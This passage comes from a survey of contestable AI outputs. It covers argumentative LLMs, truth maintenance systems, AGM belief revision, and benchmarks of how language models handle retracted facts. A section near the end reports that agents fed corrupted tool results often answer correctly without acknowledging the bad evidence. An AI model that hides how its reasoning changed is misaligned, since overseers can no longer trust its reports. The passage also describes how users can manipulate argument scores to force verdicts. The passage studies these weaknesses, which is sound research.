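People used to build such graphs by hand, which limited their use. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a language model to build them. The model writes one short argument for a claim and one against it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. A separate prompt asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is valid and makes a compelling case. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength from these scores, and the system calls the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

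Freedman and colleagues tested this on three sets of 500 claims, one each on common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medicine. Half of the claims were true. They ran seven models on every set and GPT-4o on the medical claims only, which makes 22 combinations of model and claim set.

| Method | Average accuracy, 22 combinations | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 67% | 85% |
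| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 69% | 85% |
| Ask for a confidence in the claim, without arguments | 66% | 82% |
| Argument graph, claim's base score from the model | 67% | 83% |
| Argument graph, claim's base score fixed at 0.5 | 61% | 74% |

The graphs in the table have one layer of arguments, and adding a second changed the averages by only about a point. Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with ordinary prompting and can also be explained and contested. The fourth row supports this. In the fifth row, a base score of 0.5 leaves the verdict entirely to the arguments, and accuracy is clearly worse. Most of the accuracy in the fourth row seems to come from the model's initial opinion of the claim, because asking for that opinion alone does almost as well.

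A formula gives the same graph the same result every time, but a model that weighs the arguments itself may give results that depend on how they are presented. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in real debates and compared the rankings with those of a related formula. The rankings matched only partially, and the models' performance depended heavily on the length of the debate and the order of the arguments.

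### What an edit is certain to do

Freedman and colleagues prove two guarantees for DF-QuAD on tree-shaped graphs like theirs. Raising the base score of an argument that favours the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a new favourable argument never lowers it either. Arguments that attack one of the claim's attackers count as favourable. The same changes to arguments against the claim never raise its strength.

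Chatbots offer no comparable guarantees. However, the guarantees cover only the direction of a change, so an edit may have no effect. For example, if one attacker already has a strength of 1, *A* is 1 and further attackers change nothing. Some other rules guarantee that an edit changes the result unless the claim's strength has already reached 0 or 1. No rule can guarantee that an edit makes the result more accurate.

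In the published example of a successful contest, a user lowers an attacking argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning is fallacious, which changes the answer from "false" to "true", the correct answer. Under the formula, the same edit would have changed the answer even if the argument's reasoning had been sound.

### Working backwards from the result a user wants

A user may know what the answer should be but not which numbers to change to get it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding those changes. In its graphs, each link also has a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength that passes along it. Users can therefore change how much an argument matters to the dispute separately from how far they believe it, which the base score represents.

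They first prove that the claim can take any strength from a minimum to a maximum. It is strongest when every supporting link in the graph has a weight of 1 and every attacking link a weight of 0. It is weakest when the links from its own attackers have a weight of 1, the links from its own supporters have a weight of 0, and the remaining weights make those attackers as strong as possible. In the purchasing example, with the invoice included, the price claim can take any strength from 0.09 to 0.80.

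To reach a chosen value, the algorithm measures how sensitive the claim is to each link, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats until the strength is close enough. If the links in the example start with a weight of 1, reducing a weight by 0.1 has these effects on the claim:

| Link | Change in the claim's strength |
|---|---|
| Price list supports the claim | −0.030 |
| Invoice attacks the claim | +0.021 |
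| Missing date attacks the claim | +0.006 |

The manager can see from these figures where the verdict is weakest and what it would take to defend the price. The claim gets back above 0.5 if the invoice counts for less than about half its full weight, and someone would have to justify reducing its weight that much.

Yin and colleagues ran the algorithm on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size, and it always reached the target, usually in a fraction of a second. The target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution always existed, but some requests have no solution. In their own example, a film has a strength of 0.827 and a user would prefer 0.3. Most of the film's strength comes from its base score, and by the published figures no choice of weights could bring the strength below about 0.78.

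### Whether the arguments explain the answer

Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful because the verdict is calculated from the graph, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A model's written reasoning lacks this guarantee because it may leave out whatever determined the answer. But the guarantee covers only what happens after the scores are assigned. In one example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument scored at 0.85, an attacking argument scored at 0.70 and a final strength of 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim must have had a base score of about 0.71. The two arguments raised it by about 0.04, and nothing in the graph explains the base score.

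Researchers disagree about how much a model's explanations of its own answers reveal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process, so they are unlikely to reflect introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations nevertheless help other models predict what the first model will do in similar cases, though even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. This finding also concerns explanations of an answer, whereas an argumentative system has the model argue both sides, whatever it would have answered.

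Proponents can reply that the model's hidden reasons no longer matter if the graph alone determines the verdict. This argument is strongest when the claim's base score is fixed at 0.5, but fixing it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on medical claims from 83% to 74%. Designers currently have to give up some accuracy if they want a verdict to rest entirely on arguments a user can inspect, rather than partly on an unexplained base score.

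### Who sets the scores

The formula takes base scores as given. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which applies such graphs to AI-written descriptions of company data, states that an assessor has to assign these scores and that the resulting strengths are for comparison and are not calibrated probabilities. The scores in its worked example do not come from a rating study or any other measurement.

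In argumentative LLMs, the model itself scores the arguments. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of obtaining these scores across 36 combinations of model, claims and graph. Asking the model for its confidence was best, or tied for best, in 25 combinations and never significantly worse than the best. With GPT-4o mini on claims about misconceptions, one layer of arguments and a fixed base score of 0.5 for the claim, this method was 75% accurate. Two methods that compare ten sampled texts were 61% and 51% accurate, the latter no better than guessing. The study used fairly small models and ran each test once, but gaps that large suggest that the scoring matters at least as much as the arguments.

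People might also disagree on the scores. Freedman and colleagues expect human ratings of a single argument to vary widely, so they judge the model's scores by the accuracy of the final verdict. In the purchasing example, any score above one third for the invoice is enough to reject the price, so the exact score matters little. In closer disputes, two careful reviewers could enter the same evidence and get opposite verdicts.

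### Whether a user can push any conclusion through

Users can usually change the system's decision by editing the arguments. With the claim's base score at 0.5, the system accepts the claim exactly when *S*, the combined strength of its supporters, is larger than *A*, the combined strength of its attackers. A supplier who wants the invoice outweighed can therefore lower the invoice's score or add stronger arguments for the claim. DF-QuAD also treats every argument as separate evidence, so if the manager enters the invoice twice in different words, the claim's score drops from 0.39 to 0.33.

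A high base score partly protects a claim from attack. If the price claim has a base score of 0.9 and the price list supports it with a strength of 0.6, no number of direct attackers can bring it below 0.54. But a user can get round this limit by also attacking the price list, and an attacker with a score of 1 reduces the list's strength to zero.

Even an honest user can change the verdict by choosing between two reasonable places to attach an objection. Suppose the claim starts at 0.5 again and the price list has a score of 0.85. If the manager attaches the invoice to the claim, the claim's strength is 0.52 and the system accepts it. If she attaches the invoice to the price list, as a reason to distrust the list, the claim's strength is 0.43 and the system rejects it.

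The proponents' best answer is Leofante and colleagues' requirement that an objection come with grounds. Someone still has to judge whether the grounds are good, and a formula that accepts any number between 0 and 1 can't do this. This hardly matters for a film recommendation, where the user's own taste is the standard. For a unit price, the company could let the manager add the invoice but have a purchasing officer check it and set its score. The officer could then see from the graph exactly which point is in dispute, which is a more modest benefit than a provable right to change the answer.

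### Whether people can use it

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a working version, a website that draws the graph and gives each piece of evidence a slider for its base score and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. Users can also upload documents or type an objection into a chat, which the software turns into an argument. The designers limit generated arguments to two layers to avoid overloading people, but the largest setting, with four supporters and four attackers for each argument, would put 72 arguments under a single claim.

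The paper reports no user study, and Freedman and colleagues had left human evaluation to future work. Leofante and colleagues cite user studies in which the chance to contest affected how fair people thought a system was, but perceived fairness doesn't show that people can find the faulty argument. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) favour the approach in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, but they list as open questions whether people can find the faulty argument, whether correcting a graph takes longer than doing the work alone, and whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors.

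The nearest experiment, *Confirmation bias* (2025), used arguments that people could read but not edit. Participants answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help, and some also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments did not help overall. Participants routinely deferred to the model and did worse than it would have done alone. In the few cases where the model was wrong, those who had seen both arguments were more accurate, though this came from an exploratory analysis. That result fits the suspicion that one-sided explanations partly caused the harm in Irons and colleagues' experiment. Editing a graph is more demanding than reading two arguments, and nobody has yet shown that people would do it well.

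### How far a correction reaches

An argumentative LLM builds a new graph for every claim, so the manager's correction is lost when a colleague asks about the same part the next day. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this with ArgEval, which they present in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. In ArgEval, a language model reads policy documents and builds general graphs from them. The test used clinical guidelines for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, with one graph for each treatment. Each argument has a condition that determines when it applies. For example, one argument against a treatment applies if the tumour involves brain areas that control vital functions, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and evaluates the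 rest.

If a doctor corrects an argument's score in the general graph, the correction also applies to every later patient who meets the condition. In a case study, contesting the recommendation for one case substantially improved the system's performance. A mistaken edit would affect the same patients, so a shared graph needs tighter control than a private one over who can edit it.

ArgEval applies a correction to later cases but not to other claims in the same memo. Each of its graphs is used to decide on a single option, and each of Freedman and colleagues' graphs is used to decide on a single claim. If the invoice defeats the claim that the price is 40 euros, the graph for that claim changes, but the total of 40,000 euros stays in the memo until something connects the two. Some tools that check conversations also use argument graphs, and they do record links between claims.

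## Which claims should fall when one is retracted

To withdraw the total of 40,000 euros along with the unit price, the assistant needs a *dependency record*, a stored record of which claims rest on which others. Computer scientists worked out decades ago how to use such records in programs that reason from facts and rules, and developers now build similar ones for language models. Logicians studied the same problem without stored reasons, by asking which changes to a set of beliefs are rational. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the purchasing memo.

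### Recording a reason for each claim

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a *truth maintenance system*, a program that tracks which of another program's claims are currently justified. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes a simplified version. Each claim is a *node*, and each *justification* links a conclusion to two lists of other nodes, an *inlist* and an *outlist*. The system labels a node "in" if it has at least one valid justification and "out" if it has none. A justification is valid when every node on its inlist is in and every node on its outlist is out. A claim labelled "out" may still be true, because the label means only that the system has no valid justification for it.

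The outlist lets a program assume something until evidence against it turns up. In the memo, the assistant assumes that the price list is in force because it is on file (inlist), unless the supplier has withdrawn it (outlist).

The unit price depends on this assumption, and the total, the budget conclusion and the recommendation follow in turn from the unit price. The delivery date has two separate justifications, the list and the signed email, while the factory's town depends only on the trade directory.

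If the supplier withdraws the list, the system relabels the nodes:

1. The price list goes out, because a node on its outlist has come in.
2. The unit price goes out, because the list was its only justification.
3. The total, the budget conclusion and the recommendation go out in turn.
4. The delivery date loses one justification but stays in because of the email.
5. The factory's town stays in, because its justification hasn't changed.

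Doyle's system also requires every belief to have a non-circular argument. Suppose someone checks the memo by dividing 40,000 by 1,000 and records the result as a second justification for the unit price. Without this requirement, the price and the total would keep supporting each other after the list was retracted.

The system keeps the justifications of nodes that are out. If the supplier says the next day that it withdrew the list by mistake, the price and the three claims built on it come back without any recalculation. But the system treats each claim as a symbol with no internal structure, so it can't work out new figures. If the correct price is 50 euros, the assistant has to calculate the new total itself. That total is 50,000 euros, 5,000 over the budget, so the claim that the cost fits the budget is now false as well as unsupported. At 44 euros, the new total would fit the budget,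 so that claim would return with a new justification.

Sometimes nobody withdraws the list, but the assistant notices that it conflicts with an invoice for 48 euros. Once the assistant reports the contradiction, a procedure called *dependency-directed backtracking* traces the contradiction's justifications back to the assumptions behind it and retracts one of them, such as the assumption that the list is in force. The procedure never retracts facts, so the contradiction would remain if the assistant had entered both prices as facts.

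### Labelling each claim with its assumptions

Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time, which makes it hard to compare two possibilities. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, solved this by storing with each claim the assumptions on which it ultimately rests. An *environment* is a set of assumptions, and a claim's *label* lists the environments that support it. The system keeps every label:

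- *consistent*, so that no environment in it leads to a contradiction;
- *sound*, so that the claim follows from each environment;
- *complete*, so that any consistent set of assumptions that yields the claim contains one of the listed environments;
- *minimal*, so that no listed environment contains another.

The memo needs four assumptions: the price list is in force (L), the signed email is reliable (E), the budget is 45,000 euros (B) and the trade directory is correct (D). The system counts a claim as holding if every assumption in at least one of its environments is currently accepted. After L is retracted, only E, B and D are left.

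| Claim | Label | Holds without L? |
|---|---|---|
| The unit price is 40 euros | {L} | No |
| 1,000 units cost 40,000 euros | {L} | No |
| The cost fits the budget | {L, B} | No |
| We should place the order | {L, B} | No |
| Delivery by June is possible | {L}, {E} | Yes |
| The factory is in Linz | {D} | Yes |

The result is the same as with Doyle's system, but nothing needs relabelling, so the manager can also compare two versions of the memo, one for each price list, while the dispute is open. If N is the assumption that a new list with a price of 50 euros is in force, the total of 50,000 euros has the label {N}, and the conclusion that the order exceeds the budget has the label {N, B}. L and N contradict each other, so the system records {L, N} as a *nogood*, a combination that no label may contain. Claims that depend on only one of L and N are unaffected.

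Minimal labels can also keep a copied source from counting as independent support. Suppose the supplier's clerk copied the delivery date from the price list into the email. The email then supports the date only if the list does, so its environment is {L, E}. The system drops this environment because it contains {L}, and the June date falls if the list is retracted. This works only if somebody has recorded where the clerk got the date.

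Every added assumption doubles the number of possible combinations, so twenty assumptions allow more than a million. The system doesn't list them all, though labels can still become long. De Kleer recommends his method for tasks that need many alternative solutions and says conventional systems are better at finding a single one.

### When a claim has a second source

A simpler rule than either system's is to flag every claim that can be reached by following the links forward from the retracted one. If the price list is retracted, this rule flags five of the memo's six claims. A rule that removes only claims with no remaining support removes four of those five and keeps the delivery date, which still has other support.

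Following links between claims requires less information than checking whether a claim still has support. The budget conclusion needs both the total and the limit, while the delivery date needs either the list or the email. A record that stores only arrows between claims doesn't distinguish "both" from "either". Software that checked such a record for remaining support might wrongly keep the budget conclusion because the 45,000 euro limit still stands.

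Either rule can give the wrong result for the date. If the software deletes every claim it can trace to the retracted one, the manager loses a date that a signed email supports and may postpone production unnecessarily. If it keeps every claim with a second source, and the clerk copied the date from the list, the manager plans production around a date with no support. Suppose a phone call to confirm the date costs 30 euros and late parts would cost 2,000 euros in idle machinery. The call is worth making if there is more than a 1.5% chance that the date is wrong and the call would reveal it.

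The two rules can also work together. The assistant could retract the four claims with no remaining support and qualify the delivery date by noting that one of its two sources has been withdrawn. That seems the best choice for the memo, since the note takes the manager almost no time to read. In a long report where one source supports hundreds of claims, readers might ignore such notes, so the software would need to add them only to claims that people act on.

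### Changing beliefs without stored reasons

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) developed the logicians' approach, usually called AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change*. It represents a person's beliefs as a *logically closed* set *K* of sentences, meaning that *K* contains everything that follows from it. *Contraction*, written *K* ÷ *p*, removes a sentence *p* without adding anything. *Revision* adds a sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it. To revise the price from 40 to 50 euros, one first removes the belief that it is not 50, then adds the belief that it is 50.

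The guiding principle is minimal change, which Gärdenfors (1992) calls "informational economy" in *Belief Revision*. Information is valuable, so a change should lose as little of it as possible. But logic alone rarely determines which beliefs to give up. Suppose a logically closed set of beliefs, *K*, contains "the price is 40 euros" and "the factory is in Linz". It then also contains "if the factory is in Linz, the price is 40 euros", because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its second half is true. Anyone who removes the price must also remove either the factory's location or the conditional, because together they imply the price. People would drop the conditional because they never had a separate reason to believe it, but a closed set doesn't mark which beliefs are basic and which are derived.

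AGM therefore adds a method of choosing, called *partial meet contraction*. It takes the largest subsets of *K* that don't imply *p*, selects the best of them, and keeps the sentences that the selected subsets have in common. Selecting only one subset tends to keep too much, and selecting all of them tends to keep too little. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that this method produces exactly the contractions that satisfy six basic postulates. Researchers now test language models against postulates of this kind.

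Another way to choose is to rank sentences by *epistemic entrenchment*, meaning how valuable each one is and so how reluctant a person should be to give it up. Doyle discusses an example of Gärdenfors's in which someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, then stops believing that it is raining. They should still believe that Oscar is wearing his hat if "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" ranks above "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat". The first ranks higher if Oscar wears the hat in any weather, and the second if rain is his only reason.

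By the same test, retracting the price also removes the total of 40,000 euros only if the ranking reflects that the total was based on the price alone. AGM permits other rankings, so a set of beliefs can lose the price, keep the total and satisfy every postulate. Pollock and Gillies conclude in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that a theory of belief revision has to take account of the arguments behind beliefs, as well as the beliefs and the logical relations between them.

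Logical closure has an advantage when someone disputes a derived claim. If the manager shows that the total can't be 40,000 euros, and the multiplication is right, either the price or the quantity is wrong. AGM contraction can't remove the total and keep both the price and the quantity, because the total would follow from them again. In Doyle's system, contraction deletes only the justifications for the total, so the system still accepts the price and quantity. It looks for a faulty assumption behind them only if the assistant reports a contradiction.

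### The dispute over recovery

The most controversial of the six basic postulates is *recovery*. It requires that if someone removes a belief and then adds it back, they regain everything they believed before:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

Here + means adding a sentence and everything that then follows. The postulate prevents needless losses and often gives sensible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example of a person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, then believes it again, and seems to have the same beliefs as before.

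The encyclopedia also gives counterexamples to recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source says that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although the only source for that was the novel.

The problem comes from the conditionals in a closed set. Suppose the assistant believes that a part costs 40 euros, and therefore less than 45. When the supplier withdraws the list, the assistant gives up the belief that the part costs less than 45 euros, so it must also give up the 40 euro price. Under recovery, it must still keep the conditional "if the part costs less than 45 euros, it costs 40". If the supplier then says only that the part costs less than 45 euros, the assistant must again believe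 that it costs 40. With stored reasons, the assistant restores the 40 euro price only if the list or another source supports it.

Recovery is hard to drop if beliefs form a logically closed set. One replacement requires only that every belief removed in a contraction helped to imply the unwanted one, but this entails recovery. Another method, *severe withdrawal*, avoids recovery but ties unrelated beliefs together. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of them forces her to give up the other too. The 2012 edition of the encyclopedia describes finding a plausible alternative as an open issue.

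Recovery does not generally hold for *belief bases*, which store only the beliefs a person holds directly and derive the rest when needed. If the base contains the unit price but not the total, the total can no longer be derived once the price is removed. A base therefore distinguishes basic claims from derived ones without storing every justification.

### Is it worth storing reasons?

Gärdenfors argued in 1990 that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replied that a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment that captures the same information has to change whenever the reasons change, so it probably takes at least as much work to maintain. If no justification has an outlist (a set of beliefs that must be absent for the justification to hold), the time to relabel beliefs grows at worst with the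 cube of their number. With outlists, it can grow exponentially, as can the time needed to revise beliefs by entrenchment.

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it. They add that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain the required rankings from users or data.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected that people rarely remember their reasons and often keep a belief after its original evidence has been discredited. He thought it rational to keep a belief until there is a specific reason to doubt it. On that principle, the total of 40,000 euros could stay in the memo until someone challenged the total itself. Doyle accepts that his system is a poor model of human memory but doesn't think a useful program needs to reason as people do.

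Harman's principle suits a person who can't recall where a belief came from, but it suits the memo less well because a program that stores reasons can look up what the total was based on. Gärdenfors's argument about the effort of tracking reasons is also weaker once users can contest outputs, since they will presumably get sources withdrawn more often.

### Claims in ordinary prose

All these methods need a list of separate claims and the links between them, which a memo in plain English doesn't provide. Many of the assumptions behind a claim are unstated. The total assumes there is no delivery charge, and the recommendation assumes the company still needs 1,000 parts. Doyle's system can retract only claims that someone has entered as nodes. If the supplier announces a delivery charge of 6,000 euros, the order costs 46,000 euros and exceeds the budget, but no label changes unless the record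 includes the assumption that delivery is free.

*Partial support* doesn't fit the "in" and "out" labels either. Suppose the memo calls the supplier reliable because of three punctual deliveries, and one of them turns out to have been late. If the record lists the deliveries as one joint justification, the claim falls completely. If it lists them as three separate justifications, the claim is unaffected. The argument graphs that Freedman and colleagues use can represent a partial loss. With a base score of 0.5 for the claim and for each delivery, removing one delivery lowers the claim's strength from 0.94 to 0.88. Someone still has to choose those scores, and the late delivery should perhaps also count against the supplier. A sensible assistant would keep the claim but qualify it.

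Other sentences remain true as statements about the past. "The price list gave a price of 40 euros" depends on what the document says, while "the unit price is 40 euros" also requires the list to be in force. These have to be recorded as separate claims, or retracting the second will also delete the explanation of the error. "Monday's memo recommended the order" should also stay in the record after the recommendation is retracted, because a colleague who has already acted on the memo needs to know what it said.

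The AGM model does not represent time explicitly, so the wording of each sentence has to make clear what period it covers. Which sentences should fall also depends on the reason for the retraction. If a supplier withdrew a price list because it had expired, "the part cost 40 euros last year" is still true, but if that price was a misprint from the start, the sentence has to be retracted too.

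## Whether language models drop dependent claims unaided

A language model on its own keeps no record of which claims depend on which others. When the manager writes "the supplier has withdrawn that price list", the model processes the whole conversation again, including the unchanged memo, and has to work out which of the memo's other claims have lost their support. If a false claim came from training instead of a document, it is stored in the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and removing it from the model means changing those numbers.

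### Old answers stay in the conversation

Models have trouble giving up what they have already written, including when new details make it wrong without anyone correcting it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving maths problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that learns about the melting last may already have answered "three hours". Because 8 snowballs melt every hour, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, so the model has to give up its first answer.

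The 15 models scored an average of 39% lower than when they received the whole task at once. Their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, guess at missing details, and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers. The scores of two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the others'.

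In a smaller experiment on four of the six kinds of task, the user finished by restating every piece in a single message.

| What GPT-4o received | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the pieces at once, in a new conversation | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, then all of them restated | 76.6% |

Restating the facts recovered only about half of the loss. Given the same list of facts, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the old exchange still above the list than in a new conversation, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. This supports Kim and Khashabi's advice to move a dispute to a new session. However, the simulated user only added information and never retracted any, so the 39% measures how badly models recover from their own guesses, not how they respond to a retraction.

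The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, but there is some evidence that newer ones have the same weakness. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though the follow-ups may simply have been harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, and letting the models retrieve documents did not remove it.

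### When a user corrects the evidence

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested explicit corrections using puzzles for which a program can calculate the right response after every message. In one puzzle, a hidden rule labels sets of three numbers "yes" or "no", and the model lists every rule that still fits. If 3, 8, 1 is labelled "yes", "ascending order" is ruled out, but "sum greater than 10" still fits. If a later message corrects the label to "no", "ascending order" becomes possible again and "sum greater than 10" no longer fits. In the other puzzle, the model uses meter readings to work out which part of a circuit is faulty.

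The table shows how often two models gave the wrong list straight after a correction. The instructions required the model to track which evidence was valid and to recheck every candidate after a correction. The training rewarded lists close to the right one.

| Model | Rule puzzle | Circuit puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 98% |
| The same, with instructions | 80% | 88% |
| The same, trained on the rule puzzle | 2% | 28% |
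| Qwen3.5 9B | 60% | 63% |
| The same, with instructions | 69% | 64% |
| The same, trained on the rule puzzle | 8% | 21% |

These failure rates are higher than a user would see, because Xu and colleagues counted a case as a failure if any of several repeated runs went wrong. Qwen2.5 7B also failed 99% of the cases in which the correct list stayed the same, so it probably couldn't do the puzzles at all. Qwen3.5 9B failed 47% and 43% of those cases, which suggests that corrections made the puzzles harder for it.

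Models failed more often the further the correction was from the faulty evidence. When the researchers asked them to rank all the candidates, those that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom. Doyle's system avoids this problem because it stores the justifications of claims that are out. Training on one puzzle improved performance on the other, which is encouraging, but both puzzles have a short, fixed list of possible answers, unlike a memo.

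Both models are small. The team also ran a pilot with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, and all three made substantial errors. But in that pilot the team added irrelevant remarks to the rule puzzle and didn't include corrections, so it provides little evidence about how large current models handle a withdrawn fact.

*AGM-Bench* tests seven larger models on 2,400 artificial logic problems based on the AGM postulates. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they often changed more than it required and gave up unrelated beliefs. Over several revisions in a row, they both kept retracted information and dropped claims that the new evidence didn't affect. In the memo, a model making both mistakes would keep the total of 40,000 euros and withdraw the factory's location.

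The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both models are old by now. A good score on this test also wouldn't show that a model drops dependent claims, because the AGM postulates don't require giving up a conclusion when its only reason is withdrawn.

### Accepting a fact without using it

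A model can accept a correction and still fail to apply it in the next step of its reasoning. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified facts that a model got wrong or couldn't supply, then gave it the right facts along with a question that depended on them. One question was where the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister was born. A model that still names Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister has to replace him, then the spouse, then the birthplace.

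Their benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions of this kind, 500 programming tasks and 500 maths problems. A model passes only if its final answer is right and its reasoning includes every fact the question requires. The table shows the pass rates without and with the supplied facts.

| Model | Questions about the world | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% → 13.1% | 18.7% → 18.1% | 34.8% → 33.4% |
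| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% → 77.7% | 27.2% → 27.8% | 68.8% → 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9% → 70.8% | 35.9% → 36.8% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

Supplying the facts helped two of these models a great deal with questions about the world. It helped much less with programming and maths, partly because the models already had more of the facts needed there.

Correct facts sometimes made performance worse, as Feng and colleagues stress, but many of the drops are within the margin of error, and some of the largest come from the strict scoring. When Qwen3 1.7B received the facts and could think for longer, its pass rate in maths fell from 48% to 7%, while its share of right final answers rose from 59% to 76%. It seems to have stopped writing out all the required steps.

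The drop is clearer when the prompt also contains facts for other questions. When the prompt contained the facts for 500 questions, Qwen3 8B's pass rate on questions about the world fell from 78% to 52%, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at 71%. An assistant built on a small model might therefore handle one corrected price but make errors with a whole new price list.

### Changes that nobody announces

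People often don't say that an earlier claim no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 histories in which a user's later remark implicitly makes an earlier one out of date, with both placed among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. In half of the histories, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the later remark changes one fact and so undermines a claim that depends on it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later says that they have broken a leg, so the assistant should stop assuming that they cycle.

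Each history comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old claim still holds, and one assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The third mentions neither remark but depends on the new situation ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"). The table gives the share of acceptable answers.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, dependent claim | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, dependent claim |
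|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Takes the old claim for granted | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Mentions neither remark | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, the best of any model tested without a special memory system, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Both came out in early 2026 and are the most recent models with reported results on dependent claims in any of these tests. Nearly every system did worse when a change to one claim required a change to another.

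Questions that assume the old claim is still true matter most for contesting an output. A colleague who read Monday's memo may well ask, "At 40 euros each, how many parts can we afford?" Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually report that a fact had changed when asked about it, but it mostly accepted the old fact when a question assumed it.

The main problem is failing to use the newer remark, rather than failing to find it. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory add-on running with GPT-4o mini. For the first two kinds of question, it retrieved the new remark 77.5% of the time, but when it did, it still failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those that took the old claim for granted. When it stored a new remark, the old one was often among the closest matches, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

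*STALE* is harder than an ordinary dispute because the user never states that the old claim is wrong. Some of its scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant should conclude that the user no longer lives there, though the user could be on holiday. Experts reviewed all the scenarios, but a model could still reasonably keep the old belief in such a case, or ask. The low scores are therefore good evidence that models miss implied changes, but weaker evidence about what they do when a user says plainly that a price list is void.

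### One corrupted tool result

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* measured what happens after an AI agent picks up a false premise from its own search and lookup tools. The experiments started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent used the ReAct method, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls. The researchers replaced one *load-bearing* tool result, meaning one that the answer depended on, with a corrupted version and let the agent continue from that point. All later tool calls returned uncorrupted results.

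They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. But 54.8% were right without the agent ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both figures are shares of all judged runs, as the wording suggests, 1,000 runs would divide like this:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Right answer, and the agent acknowledged the bad evidence | 327 |
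| Right answer, and the agent never mentioned it | 548 |
| Wrong answer | 125 |

The choice of model made the most difference. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. Neither model is current, and newer ones may recover more often, though that wouldn't make their recoveries more transparent.

Agents often noticed when a result was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually didn't notice one that was fluent but false. Last year's price list is an example of the second kind, because it looks just like a current one. *Tools Fail* (2024) had already pointed out that most tool failures give no sign of an error, whereas a badly formed request to a tool often produces an error message.

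### Why a right answer doesn't show a retraction

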